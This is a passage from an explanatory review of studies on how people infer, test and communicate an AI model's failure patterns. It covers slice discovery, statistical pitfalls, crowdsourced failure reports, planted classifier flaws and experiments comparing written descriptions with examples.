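The significance test doesn't solve this. The p-value for informal tone was far below 0.001, but that only means the difference the validator measured was unlikely to be zero. With thousands of texts, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

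A more elaborate method also doesn't guarantee better hypotheses. Stringham and colleagues adapted the 2023 system to describe language models' errors, and compared it with showing GPT-4o all the failures and asking what they had in common. The simpler method recovered known failure patterns better in six of seven cases. But the comparison measured recall, which doesn't penalize a method for proposing false patterns.

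### Scoring the sentences themselves

In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) use the term "language-based error explainability" for the task of describing a vision model's failures in words. To score descriptions, they start with a fixed list of sentences, such as "An image taken at night," and calculate the model's average performance on the images that fit each one. A sentence counts as a failure description only if the performance gap, which is the model's overall average minus its average on those images, is greater than a threshold, β.

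The sentences that pass form an answer key. Csurka and colleagues can then give a method a group of difficult images, let it choose sentences from the list, and measure what share of its choices are on the key, which they call the hardness ratio. They also measure what share of the key the method found across all groups (the true positive rate). The Jaccard index is the number of sentences in both the method's choices and the key, divided by the number in either. A method that chose every sentence on the list would have a perfect true positive rate but a poor Jaccard index.

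Their "coverage ratio" is the share of a group's images that a sentence fits, so it measures coherence, not the share of errors explained. The method that chose the sentences closest to each group's images had the best coverage ratios but sometimes very low hardness ratios. Johnson and colleagues likewise found that a coherent slice did not make a person's hypothesis more likely to be correct.

Csurka and colleagues, for example, tested a model trained on photographs taken in clear daylight to label street scenes. On a dataset of difficult driving conditions, several methods described groups of hard images as foggy or rainy. These descriptions fitted the images, but the model's performance in fog and rain was not far enough below its average for them to pass. Both conditions did pass on two other street datasets.

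This is probably because the first dataset contains so many difficult images that its average is already low. The model could be equally bad on foggy images in every dataset and still have a large gap on one and a small gap on another. A report that gives a performance gap therefore needs to state which inputs the average includes. "Taken at night" was a safer description, since it passed on all three datasets.

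The scores also depend on who writes the list of sentences. One list written by a language model included "taken at night," "mesmerizing moonlight" and "enigmatic night," which all had similar scores. A method that could choose only a few sentences lost marks for omitting the synonyms, even if it had identified darkness as the problem.

### How a test can give the wrong answer

A tester can easily collect new photographs that are too similar to the old ones. Suppose one dusk photograph in ten shows a half-hidden sign in snow, and the detector misses 90% of these signs but only 25% of the others. It then misses 31.5% of stop signs at dusk, barely more than the 28% it misses in general. If the tester searches for images that resemble the original five, the results will mostly show half-hidden signs in snow, and the failure rate will look close to 90%. AdaVision's searches are designed to move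 toward known failures, which helps testers find more of them but makes the results a poor basis for estimating how common they are.

Johnson and colleagues searched by description, which avoids copying the original failures, but the top results may still be the most stereotypical examples of dusk. The tester can reduce this problem by drawing photographs at random from a large collection and labeling them by hand, or by choosing a sample with different roads, seasons and cameras.

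Testing many hypotheses creates a different problem. If a tester checks 100 false hypotheses and accepts any with a p-value below 0.05, about five will pass by chance. A report that listed only those five would look convincing, so the reader also needs to know about the roughly 95 that failed.

Zhong and colleagues faced this problem in 2023, when their system produced 3,296 discoveries. They chose 21 and spent about $1,500 on human ratings to test them on the unused half of the data. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. For a 10% share and 21 hypotheses, the limit is 10% × rank ÷ 21, so the limit for the 13th p-value is about 6.2%. The procedure accepts the hypothesis with the last p-value that meets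 its limit, and all those ranked before it. It accepted 13 of the 21, of which about one would be false on average.

The correction does not make the estimated gaps accurate. If a tester tests 50 hypotheses on 40 photographs each, chance probably makes the largest gap look bigger than it is. The tester should measure that gap again on new photographs before reporting its size.

Generated inputs are useful when real ones are scarce, but they may not match the description. Suppose a tester generates 40 pictures of stop signs at dusk, and in ten of them the sign is a red smear that no driver would recognize. The detector misses all ten, along with nine of the other 30. Its measured failure rate is 47.5%, but its failure rate on the pictures that fit the description is 30%. The measured rate can also be too low, for example if the generator draws dusk as a bright sunset that lights up every sign.

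Zhong and colleagues had the same problem with text in 2022, when they asked GPT-3 to write examples that fitted each of their hypotheses. Some did not fit, so three paid raters judged every example and the majority decided. Others fitted too literally. For the hypothesis "loves school," GPT-3 might write "I love school," so the researchers banned certain words for each hypothesis. A tester who uses generated pictures can similarly have someone remove the bad ones before running the detector. If that person already knows which signs the detector missed, they will be tempted to keep those pictures and look for faults in the ones it got right.

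## What people conclude from failing examples alone

A developer who receives five photographs of stop signs that a model missed, without an explanation, will probably come up with one. Johnson and colleagues developed their method of checking hypotheses to find out how often such explanations are true.

### Sixty groups of photographs

The researchers trained ResNet-18, a small image model, to detect objects in everyday photographs, and focused on airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They made 60 groups of photographs, each showing one of these objects. Twenty were random selections of photographs in which the model had missed the object. Domino and another slice discovery algorithm, PlaneSpot, produced 20 groups each by clustering photographs that looked alike and that the model tended to get wrong. Domino used CLIP to judge similarity, while PlaneSpot used the activity inside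 ResNet-18.

Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each described 12 groups of photographs. For each group, a student saw 20 photographs, with the model's errors outlined in red, and wrote one description of where the model was failing. Three students described each group, which made 180 hypotheses. The students saw slightly more than failures, since some of the algorithms' groups included photographs that the model got right, and the students had also seen 40 random photographs of each object.

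Johnson and colleagues found enough matching photographs to test 136 of these. With the threshold for the performance gap at 20 percentage points, 70 of the 136, or 51%, were correct, but the share depended on where the photographs came from:

| Source of the photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs out of 20 that fitted the student's description, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
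| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. About two-thirds of the time, students who saw random errors wrote a false hypothesis. A developer who receives unsorted failures may do no better.

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. When Johnson and colleagues compared each group with all the photographs of the object, instead of the 100 that CLIP ranked highest, the share of correct hypotheses fell from 51% to 37%. When they also changed how they searched for matching photographs, it rose to 68%. Domino came first and random errors last each time. The 44 untested hypotheses add more uncertainty, since the share correct among all 180 could range from 39%, if all 44 are false, to 63%, if all are true.

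### Why a tidy group can mislead

A description that fits most of the photographs in a group may be no more likely to be correct than one that fits fewer. Researchers have often judged slice discovery algorithms by whether people can find a description that fits most of each slice. Among the hypotheses from two of these algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses. The correlation between the number of photographs that fitted and the size of the performance gap was only 0.08. With only about 85 hypotheses, the study could have missed a weak relationship, but a strong one is unlikely.

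Johnson and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these algorithms select photographs. An algorithm that looks for similar errors can return the failures from a group of photographs on which the model does well overall.

Suppose 400 of the tester's 1,000 stop-sign photographs show the sign next to a tree, and the detector misses 100 of those signs and 280 overall. Its failure rate next to trees is 25%, slightly below its overall rate of 28%. An algorithm could still pick out 20 of the 100 misses and present them as a slice. A reader would see 20 missed signs, each next to a tree, and wrongly conclude that trees cause the problem.

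The reader has confused how often failures involve trees with how often photographs with trees fail. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, connects the two:

failure rate with trees = overall failure rate × (share of failures with trees ÷ share of all photographs with trees)

Trees appear in 100 of the 280 failures, or 35.7%, and in 40% of all the photographs. The overall failure rate is 28%, so the failure rate with trees is 28% × (35.7 ÷ 40) = 25%. Someone who sees only the failures can't tell that trees are common among them because they are common in all the photographs.

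The 40 random photographs partly protected Johnson and colleagues' students against this mistake. About 16 of 40 random stop signs would stand next to a tree, which a careful reader might notice. A sample of 40 helps much less with a rarer condition. If 6% of the photographs were taken at dusk, the sample would contain two or three, too few to estimate how often the detector fails at dusk.

Several students said they wanted to see more photographs. One wanted to retrieve others from the dataset to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was." Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should let people test their hypotheses this way, and should also retrieve photographs that contradict them. Most existing tools retrieve photographs similar to those that led to the hypothesis, which can make people more confident in a mistaken one.

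### Three readers, three explanations

All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. One of these groups showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. Disagreement may be higher than these figures suggest, because two people compared the descriptions and Johnson and colleagues counted a pair as equivalent if either person judged it equivalent.

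The instructions may have caused some of the disagreement. In a pilot study, people could describe the failures however they liked and often named two conditions, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal." The main study asked for a single condition that fitted as many photographs as possible. If a group contained two flaws, two students could each have correctly described a different one.

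Johnson and colleagues point out that disagreement can also be useful, because a team can discuss several explanations of the same failures. If three people looked at the five stop-sign photographs and one blamed snow, another dusk and the third obstruction, the developer would know to test each condition separately, whereas a single reader might have thought of only one.

If three people each proposed a hypothesis, and each hypothesis had an independent 61% chance of being correct, at least one would be correct 94% of the time (1 − 0.39³). The real figure is probably lower, because people looking at the same misleading photographs are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The developer would also have to find out which hypothesis was correct. But the possible gain is a good reason to include raw examples even in a report that contains a hypothesis, since other readers need them to propose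 alternatives.

### Failures with a stranger's explanation

People who report a failure often add a guess about its cause. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, studied how developers use these guesses. They trained a model to detect, with over 99% accuracy, whether a person in a photograph was wearing glasses. Then they paid members of the public to look at photographs the model had got wrong and write a sentence about why. One person blamed rimless, reflective glasses.

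They collected 163 of these reports and built a tool, Deblinder, to help developers read them. It extracts common phrases and arranges them on a map, with related words such as "frames" and "rims" close together and frequent phrases in larger type. The developer can click on a phrase to see the reports it came from and their photographs, then group some of them under a named hypothesis. To test the hypothesis, the developer can run the model on new photographs, or edit an old one and see whether the model's answer changes. For example, to test the idea that the model misses clear frames, the developer could darken the frames in a photograph.

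Ten people with at least three years' experience of machine learning, eight PhD candidates and two software developers, tried the tool. Each was asked for two or three hypotheses. Seven named thin, clear or missing rims, five named dark or tinted lenses, and four named covered eyes. They seem to have agreed more than Johnson and colleagues' students did, although the two studies measured agreement differently. All ten had the same reports, and the map made the most common explanations easy to see, so they may have been repeating the most popular opinion among the people who wrote the reports.

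That opinion could be wrong. Cabrera and colleagues warn that the model might do well on most people with clear glasses, even if many reports mention clear glasses. The reporters might also have picked the wrong detail. If everyone with clear glasses in the failing photographs wore them low on the nose, their position might be the real cause. One of the ten participants did not realize at first that all the reports were about errors, so could not have known that the successes were missing.

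Three participants were unsure how general to make a hypothesis. One hesitated between "face is obstructed" and hair covering the face. Another started with a broad hypothesis and narrowed it when testing did not support it, which is sensible if testing takes little effort.

Cabrera and colleagues tested whether the hypotheses could improve the model, though they did not measure a performance gap for each one. They retrained the model with 673 extra photographs, which included people with clear glasses and people with covered faces, and compared this with retraining on 644 ordinary photographs of people with and without glasses. The model trained on the targeted photographs did better at almost every size of training set, though the benefit shrank as the set grew. The participants had probably found at least one real weakness. Because the extra photographs covered two conditions at once,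 the experiment cannot show whether both hypotheses were correct.

For a second model, which captioned pictures of animals, Cabrera and colleagues asked people how the caption was wrong instead of why. The reports showed that captions for pictures of standing dogs often mentioned a frisbee that wasn't there. A member of the public can see that a picture has no frisbee but can only guess why a model failed to detect a pair of glasses, so reports of how a model failed are probably more reliable than reports of why. Both kinds of report require people to understand the model's inputs and outputs. The participants thought the approach would work for detecting pedestrians but generally not for financial data.

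### Recognizing a planted flaw

People's conclusions are easier to judge if the researchers know the right answer in advance. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 flaws in an image classifier by retraining it so that each of 12 triggers would produce a particular wrong label. Four triggers were objects that occur naturally in photographs. When a photograph contained a fork, for example, the classifier tended to label the photograph as a cicada. Another four were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face. The last four were visual styles that changed the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin.

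They then used nine tools to work out the triggers without any photographs known to contain them. Most of the tools generate images designed to produce the wrong label or to activate particular parts of the network. The researchers divided 1,000 participants into ten equal groups. Nine groups each saw the images from one tool, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each flaw, participants looked at ten images per tool and chose the trigger from eight options.

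People chose correctly 49% of the time with the best single tool, while guessing would give the right answer 12.5% of the time. No tool worked for the flaws triggered by a visual style. People who saw the images from all nine tools did best overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These participants had an easier task than someone reading a flaw report, because they only had to recognize the trigger in a list. A person who would never have thought of a fork might still choose it over seven worse options. Casper and colleagues suspect that some correct answers were accidental, since people had to choose something even when the images looked like random noise. They also note that planted flaws tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than natural ones. But generated images can be much harder to interpret than ordinary photographs, so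 the results don't show how well people would do with a set of real failures.

Real photographs can be ambiguous too. One of the tools searches for real pictures that cause a particular mistake when pasted into another photograph. In a separate test, Casper and colleagues used it to make a classifier confuse two dog breeds, the redbone and the vizsla. The pictures it found shared several features, including brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and the researchers could not tell by looking which of these caused the confusion.

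Software that highlights the important part of a photograph may not solve this problem. Casper and colleagues tried 16 such methods on photographs that contained a pasted trigger, and checked how well the highlighted area matched the trigger's position. Only one method consistently beat a simple program that finds edges. It covers parts of the photograph and reruns the model to measure how the output changes, much as a Deblinder user does with an edited photograph.

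### Naming the flaw without a list

In a follow-up competition, teams had to identify the secret triggers of four more planted flaws in their own words instead of choosing from a list. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that five teams submitted guesses. Two named all four triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two named three, and one named only the spoon. These teams were specialists who could use any method, so their success is only weak evidence of what an ordinary reader would conclude from a few examples.

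The team that found only the spoon wrongly guessed "barrel" for the flaw that made the classifier label images as drums, and "boxing gloves" for the one that made it label them as punching bags. Barrels look like drums, and boxing gloves often appear with punching bags. Instead of the planted trigger, the team seems to have found things that the classifier would normally associate with the wrong label. Someone who sees a photograph wrongly labeled as a drum could make the same mistake by looking for whatever in it most resembles a drum.

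The competition also repeated the multiple-choice test on the original 12 flaws. Instead of images, one entry gave people five words or phrases for each flaw, chosen because the altered classifier was more sensitive to them than an unaltered one. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, this entry came third of four, behind two that used generated images. The winner set a new record, though the styles remained difficult for everyone. But the team that used words was also one of the two that named all four secret triggers, so the words may have been more useful to a specialist who could keep testing new ones.

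### Writing a lesson from nine examples

People can also draw conclusions from examples of an AI system's successes and failures together. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, asked people to answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. For each question, people could give their own answer or let an AI answer for them. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, so the correct lesson was always that the AI was good or bad at a particular topic.

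Fifty people studied nine examples, each from a different topic. After answering each question, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They then saw two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of similar questions, and wrote down a lesson. They could consult their lessons during a test of 15 new questions, in which they had to decide, without seeing the AI's answer, whether to use the AI.

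Of the 50 people who also received contrasting examples and a list of typical words, 25 wrote accurate lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of the topic. For example, one person wrote that the AI was good at "people" when the topic was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a separate group of 50, who studied examples chosen by another method and didn't receive the additional material, only 14 wrote accurate lessons. The additional material probably helped, but the choice of examples could also explain the difference.

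In the test, people who had written accurate lessons scored 62.8 on a 100-point scale that measures how closely an answer matches the correct one. Those who had written inaccurate lessons scored 53.5. The lessons may not have caused the difference, because people who read carefully would probably do better at both tasks. Everyone who had studied the nine examples averaged 58.2. A third group, which had no teaching but could see the AI's answers during the test, scored 57.6.

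Even people with accurate lessons often ignored them. The answers they took from the AI scored 53.4, not much better than the 46.7 the AI would have scored by answering every question. If they had used the AI only on topics where they knew it was reliable, nearly all the answers they took from it would have been right.

Real failures are usually less tidy than these. Mozannar and colleagues first examined a real question-answering model, but found only a few small areas where it tended to fail. They used a simulation so they could tell whether a lesson was correct. So probably fewer than half of people would accurately describe a real model's failures after nine examples.

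### Newer tools, but no new test of readers

These studies are small or artificial, and their models are now old. Johnson and colleagues' participants were students looking at everyday objects. A radiologist reading X-rays might notice patterns that a student would miss, but might also be more confident in a wrong explanation. Today's models make fewer simple mistakes, so a reader may have fewer failures to compare. But the effect of selecting only failures follows from arithmetic, so it does not depend on the model's age.

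As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of Johnson and colleagues' study. One obstacle is that researchers in this field lack a common way to judge results. *HiBug2* (2025) reports finding no standard evaluation for slice discovery, and cites Johnson and colleagues for the point that people can describe the same data in very different ways.

Some newer tools address the problems the study identified. *VISLIX* (2025) lets users type a description of a scene, retrieves matching examples and lets them decide whether to keep the hypothesis. This is close to what Johnson and colleagues' students asked for. Zhang and colleagues include correct detections as well as errors when they calculate a model's performance on each slice, so a condition that is merely common among the failures should not be mistaken for a weakness.

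Other work still evaluates the groups without testing what people would conclude from them. *CB-SLICE* (2026) measures whether the items in each slice mostly come from the same known group of errors. This is a better test than visual similarity because the researchers already know that the model fails on those groups. But even when a slice passes, readers can explain its failures differently.

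## Whether a written description helps people predict new failures

Readers who receive only failing examples often explain them wrongly, so a reporter who has tested a hypothesis could help by writing it down. The reader still has to work out which new inputs the hypothesis applies to and how likely the model is to fail on them. Studies of AI failures have mostly combined descriptions with examples, so it is hard to tell which of the two helped. Psychologists have compared words and demonstrations more directly, though in a game.

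### Teaching with words or by demonstration

In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) put people in pairs. One person, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect colored shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. The learner saw the shapes and colors but not the values. For half the pairs, pink circles were worth the most, other circles were worth less, triangles were worth nothing, and squares had negative values.

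The other person, the teacher, could see the values. After each round, some teachers sent written messages, while others replayed the round as the learner watched. Some teachers also saw the learner's shapes and colors, but the rest saw only the values. The 164 pairs had these average final scores:

| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw shapes, colors and values | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
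| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

Players without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the shapes didn't help on average. These teachers wrote things like "top left corner is the best," which was useless in the next round, when the objects were in different places. Demonstrations worked about equally well whether or not the teacher could see the shapes. Most teachers played as well as they could, which didn't require knowing what a valuable object looked like to the learner.

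When teachers could see everything, learners scored similarly whether they read messages or watched demonstrations, but they learned different things. Only the learners who read messages gave pink circles the extra weight they deserved. Those who watched demonstrations tended to learn the simpler rule that circles are good. The messages also had gaps, because many teachers named the best objects immediately but mentioned much later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

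Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, varied how complicated the rule was. Each object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which made eight kinds. Under the easiest rules, one property decided an object's value. A harder rule might make solid pink shapes and hollow blue shapes valuable. After ten rounds, learners said which of the eight kinds were valuable. Among the 208 pairs, those who used words did better than those who used demonstrations, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complicated. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one, although the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.045).

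Some flaws are like the harder rule. For example, a detector might miss dirty stop signs by day and clean ones at night, when they reflect the headlights. You can state this exactly in one sentence, but someone who looks at ten photographs of missed signs may notice the dirt and dismiss the clean signs as exceptions.

### When reporter and overseer lack shared terms

In a second experiment with 284 pairs, Sumers and colleagues again hid the objects' features from some teachers. This badly hurt the teachers who used words but not those who used demonstrations. A reporter who can't see the important property is in a similar position. Suppose the detector fails on images that one camera model has compressed too heavily. The reporter may notice only that the failures come from Elm Street, where the car with that camera drives. A developer who reads "misses stop signs on Elm Street" will look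 for something unusual about the street. If the reporter attaches the original image files, the developer can find the compression settings in them.

The same problem can arise when both people see the property but have different words for it. A radiologist's name for a pattern in an X-ray may mean nothing to the engineer who has to collect more images of it. An example lets the engineer ask someone else what the pattern is. A screenshot or a paraphrase of the input may remove the detail that matters, so the reporter should send the original.

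Demonstrations move some of the work from the teacher to the learner. With the harder rule in the second experiment, teachers found demonstrations easy to give, but learners struggled to interpret them. Sumers and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a teacher could demonstrate first and then correct specific misunderstandings in words. For example, a reporter could attach the five stop-sign photographs and add that the detector does find signs in snow at noon.

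Both formats had advantages in the game that they would not have in a flaw report. The teachers knew which objects were valuable, but a reporter's hypothesis may be false. The demonstrations also showed which objects to avoid, whereas a set of failing examples leaves out the successes. The learners also had ten rounds to test what they had understood.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues, whose IntegrAI method refines descriptions using counterexamples, also tested whether those descriptions help people work with an AI system. In their first task, people decided whether each blurred road photograph contained a traffic light. They could see the AI's answer and confidence.

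Some participants first took a series of lessons. In each one, they judged a photograph and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then read a description of the group of photographs it came from and advice on whether to rely on the AI for that group. They also saw how accurate the AI and people were on the group, and could browse more of its photographs. Participants in another condition got only the example and the feedback in each lesson. Each condition had 50 people, and each person was tested on 20 photographs.

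| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with the AI, after examples and feedback | 80.4% |
| People with the AI, after examples, feedback and descriptions | 82.6% |

The full lessons, which included written descriptions as well as examples and feedback, raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points over no lessons, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). Examples and feedback alone did not produce a significant improvement. These results do not establish that the descriptions made the difference, because Mozannar and colleagues did not test the two kinds of lesson against each other. The gap between them is 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 (√(1.3² + 1.4²)), so it could easily be due to chance.

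The lessons differed in the groups they used as well as in format. The full lessons used groups that IntegrAI found, where people relied on the AI too much or too little. The shorter lessons used groups from Domino, which looks for the AI's errors. Better groups could explain the gap even if the descriptions had no effect.

The wording of the descriptions makes this more plausible. One was "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage," which would fit most photographs taken from a car. Several of the other nine were almost as broad. Participants could hardly have used such broad descriptions to decide when to trust the AI on a photograph, so the accuracy figures or the extra photographs may have been more useful.

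In the second task, people answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. People alone scored 52.8%, and the AI alone scored 72.9%. Together they scored 75.0% without lessons and 74.4% with them, so the lessons had no visible effect.

One reason may be that even the people without lessons had some information about the AI. Everyone who worked with it first read a card about it. For the exam questions, the card listed the AI's accuracy by subject, including 42% for global facts and 86% for psychology and sociology. That is already a written description of where the model fails, so the study shows only that further lessons added nothing to it. GPT-3.5-turbo also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, which sometimes said that the model couldn't answer the question.

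### Why the choice of measure changes the verdict

Stringham and colleagues investigated why the exam lessons had failed. They first used coverage and error ratio to check whether the model had any failure patterns worth teaching, and found that it did. In the health section of MMLU, for example, two subjects accounted for 36.7% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors.

They then tested whether automatic methods could find such patterns by giving each method a model's errors and scoring its descriptions against the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). A description that scored 4 usually had enough detail to teach, while one that scored 3 often left out something important. Across seven combinations of model and test, average scores ranged from 2.86 to 4.47 for the simple method of asking GPT-4o what the errors had in common, and from 2.40 to 3.13 for IntegrAI. When the pattern was abstract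 algebra, the simple method mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups, while IntegrAI described "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning," which could apply to most of the math section. No method scored above 3 for virology.

Poor descriptions could therefore explain why the lessons failed, but Stringham and colleagues also suspected the earlier study's measure of success, which was how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help. Stringham's team instead asked people whether they would use the AI for a question, which doesn't require knowing the answer.

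Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, judged 20 exam questions this way. They then studied the descriptions from Mozannar and colleagues' study and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people improved, so they seemed to have learned something even though the descriptions were flawed. The average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. People without a graduate-level background in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others.

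Both results can be right, because a person can know that the AI will fail without being able to do any better. If the person responds to a warning by answering the question alone, then roughly:

gain in accuracy = share of questions the warning covers × share of those on which the person stops using the AI × (person's accuracy − AI's accuracy)

Suppose a warning covers 20% of the questions and leads people to stop using the AI on half of them. If people get 50% of those questions right on their own and the AI gets 42%, their overall accuracy rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.08, or 0.8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between Mozannar and colleagues' groups was about 2.4 points, so their study could not have detected a gain this small. If people got only 35% right on their own, a perfectly accurate warning would lower their score. The traffic-light task had more room for improvement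 because people and the AI were about equally accurate overall but could do well on different photographs.

The newer measure suits auditors, who need to predict where a model will fail. Users mainly want the right answer. Outside a laboratory, they can often look it up or ask an expert, so a warning would be more valuable than it was in the exam study.

The newer result also has weaknesses. The study had no group that judged the questions twice without any teaching, so some of the improvement could come from thinking about the same questions again. More seriously, Stringham and colleagues marked people's judgments against the descriptions taught in the lessons, so the study measured whether people could apply the descriptions, which is not quite the same as predicting the AI's errors. For questions that matched no description, people scored 0% before the lessons and 63% afterward. The expected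 answer was apparently "uncertain," and nobody could have known before the lessons which questions the descriptions would leave out.

The results for machine learning questions show how much scores depend on the way predictions are marked. After the lessons, people became more likely to predict that the AI would fail on these questions, probably because a description warned about math. Their score on them fell from 50% to 8%. But according to the card in the earlier study, the AI answered only 43% of machine learning questions correctly. The few in the test may have been ones it got right, but the participants' pessimism about the subject was reasonable.

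### Warnings beside the right cases

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, showed each description only on the cases it covered, so people didn't have to work out where it applied. They gave each of 225 people one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labeling satellite images or identifying birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and others saw the answers plus a warning whenever a case belonged to one of two groups on which the AI did badly. A warning might give the model's accuracy for that type of case, such as 20%.

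The researchers made up the AI's answers to control its mistakes. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five cases in one weak group and one of five in the other. On the review and bird tasks, people who saw the AI's answers and the warnings did significantly better than people who worked alone, but not significantly better overall than people who saw the answers without warnings.

The warnings clearly helped with one of the weak groups, which contained two similar kinds of woodpecker. People could tell the birds apart on their own, but they did worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers without a warning. With a warning, they did about as well as people working alone.

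With the reviews, the warnings were correct and appeared at the right time, but they did not improve participants' accuracy on the weak groups. Participants could have used the warnings mechanically. A review was either real or fake, so if the AI's answer was 20% likely to be right, the opposite answer was 80% likely to be right. The warnings didn't include instructions, and Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to overrule the AI.

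Showing people a description when it applies may also lower their accuracy. In another condition of the traffic-light and exam studies, Mozannar and colleagues gave participants no lessons beforehand. Instead, software matched each case to a description and displayed that description with advice. Accuracy was higher with the advice than without it on traffic lights (81.4% vs. 77.2%) but lower on exam questions (69.8% vs. 75.0%). Neither difference was significant after correction.

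Cabrera and colleagues report that seeing warnings about some cases also made people rely on the AI more on cases without warnings. This was sensible in their experiment because the AI was nearly always right on those cases. In practice, a case may have no warning because nobody has tested that kind of input. If the known patterns account for only a small share of a model's errors, a list of warnings could make people too confident about everything else.

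People who saw no warnings sometimes found a broader pattern. One participant in the bird task wrote that the AI recognized the main kind of bird but "might get the sub class incorrect." This correctly described what the two weak groups had in common and, unlike a warning about two woodpeckers, would have helped with other similar species.

### Reading too much into a sentence

An accurate description of how an AI does on one subject can make people worse at predicting its failures on another. In Stringham and colleagues' study, the lessons taught people that the AI did well on sociology. Some of the test questions asked for moral judgments about short scenarios, which no description mentioned. Before the lessons, participants predicted failure 16 times on these questions. Afterward, they did so only three times, and their score fell from 64% to 12%. They had probably decided that moral scenarios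 were close enough to sociology for the description to apply.

Examples can lead to the same mistake. In the game with more complicated rules, a learner who saw the teacher collect mostly triangles might conclude that every triangle was valuable. But a reporter can guard against this more easily in a written description, by naming a similar case where the failure does not occur. For example, the reporter could write "Misses stop signs at dusk, but not at night under streetlights" to show where the problem stops, if they have tested both conditions.

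A reader may also take a higher failure rate to mean that the model will always fail. The teaching method that Stringham and colleagues studied encourages this mistake because it turns each failure pattern into advice not to use the model for that kind of question. This advice could result even when the model gets two-thirds of those questions right. Following it may be wise if errors would do serious harm, but a reader who expects the model to fail every time will be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

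None of these studies measured how often readers make this mistake, but its effect on their forecasts is easy to calculate. Suppose again that the detector misses 60% of stop signs at dusk and 28% overall. Three readers each forecast the probability that it will miss the sign in a new dusk photograph. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a miss counts as 1 and a detected sign as 0. A lower average score is better.

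| Reader | Forecast for each dusk photograph | Correct yes-or-no guesses | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the overall rate | 28% | 40% | 0.34 |
| Knows the rate at dusk | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Thinks the detector always fails at dusk | 100% | 60% | 0.40 |

If a researcher asks only for yes-or-no guesses, the second and third readers look equally good, because both guess that the model will miss every sign. But the third reader's forecasts are worse than those of someone who never read the report. It is therefore safer to write "misses 60% of stop signs at dusk, against 28% overall" than "misses stop signs at dusk," even though both are true.

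Yes-or-no guesses can also fail to show that a description is useful. The classifier that confused flies with bees failed on about 4% of generated pictures of flies on flowers, roughly nine times its usual rate. The best guess for any one picture is still that the classifier will succeed, so people would make the same guesses whether or not they had read the description. But the description could still help a developer choose which pictures to add to the training data.

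### An experiment that changes only the format

A brief search found no study since 2025 that changes only the format in which people see an AI's failures. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) had people judge loan applications with an AI's help. Some saw the three most similar applicants, while others saw a written rule. But these examples and rules explained single decisions, not where the AI tended to fail.

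To test this, researchers would start with a flaw already confirmed on new inputs, such as the detector's trouble with dusk. They would randomly divide people into five groups and give everyone the same background information and reading time. One group would receive a sentence with the measured failure rate, a second would receive ten photographs of missed signs, and a third would receive both. A fourth would receive photographs of both missed and detected signs, because failures alone can make a common condition look like a cause. The fifth would receive no report.

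Everyone would then estimate, without feedback, the chance of failure for 40 new photographs, and the researchers would compare these estimates with what the detector did. Some photographs should show dusk scenes in which the detector finds the sign. Others should resemble dusk without fitting the description, such as a dark tunnel at noon, to test whether readers apply the description too broadly. The researchers could also ask people which repair they would choose, to test whether better predictions lead to better decisions.

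The researchers would need to repeat this with several flaws. The game suggests that sentences have their biggest advantage when a flaw depends on a combination of properties, and that examples are better when the reporter can't name the important property. Some of the sentences should also be false, because in practice many are. A reader with only a false sentence has little reason to doubt it, but one who also has the photographs might notice that it doesn't fit them.

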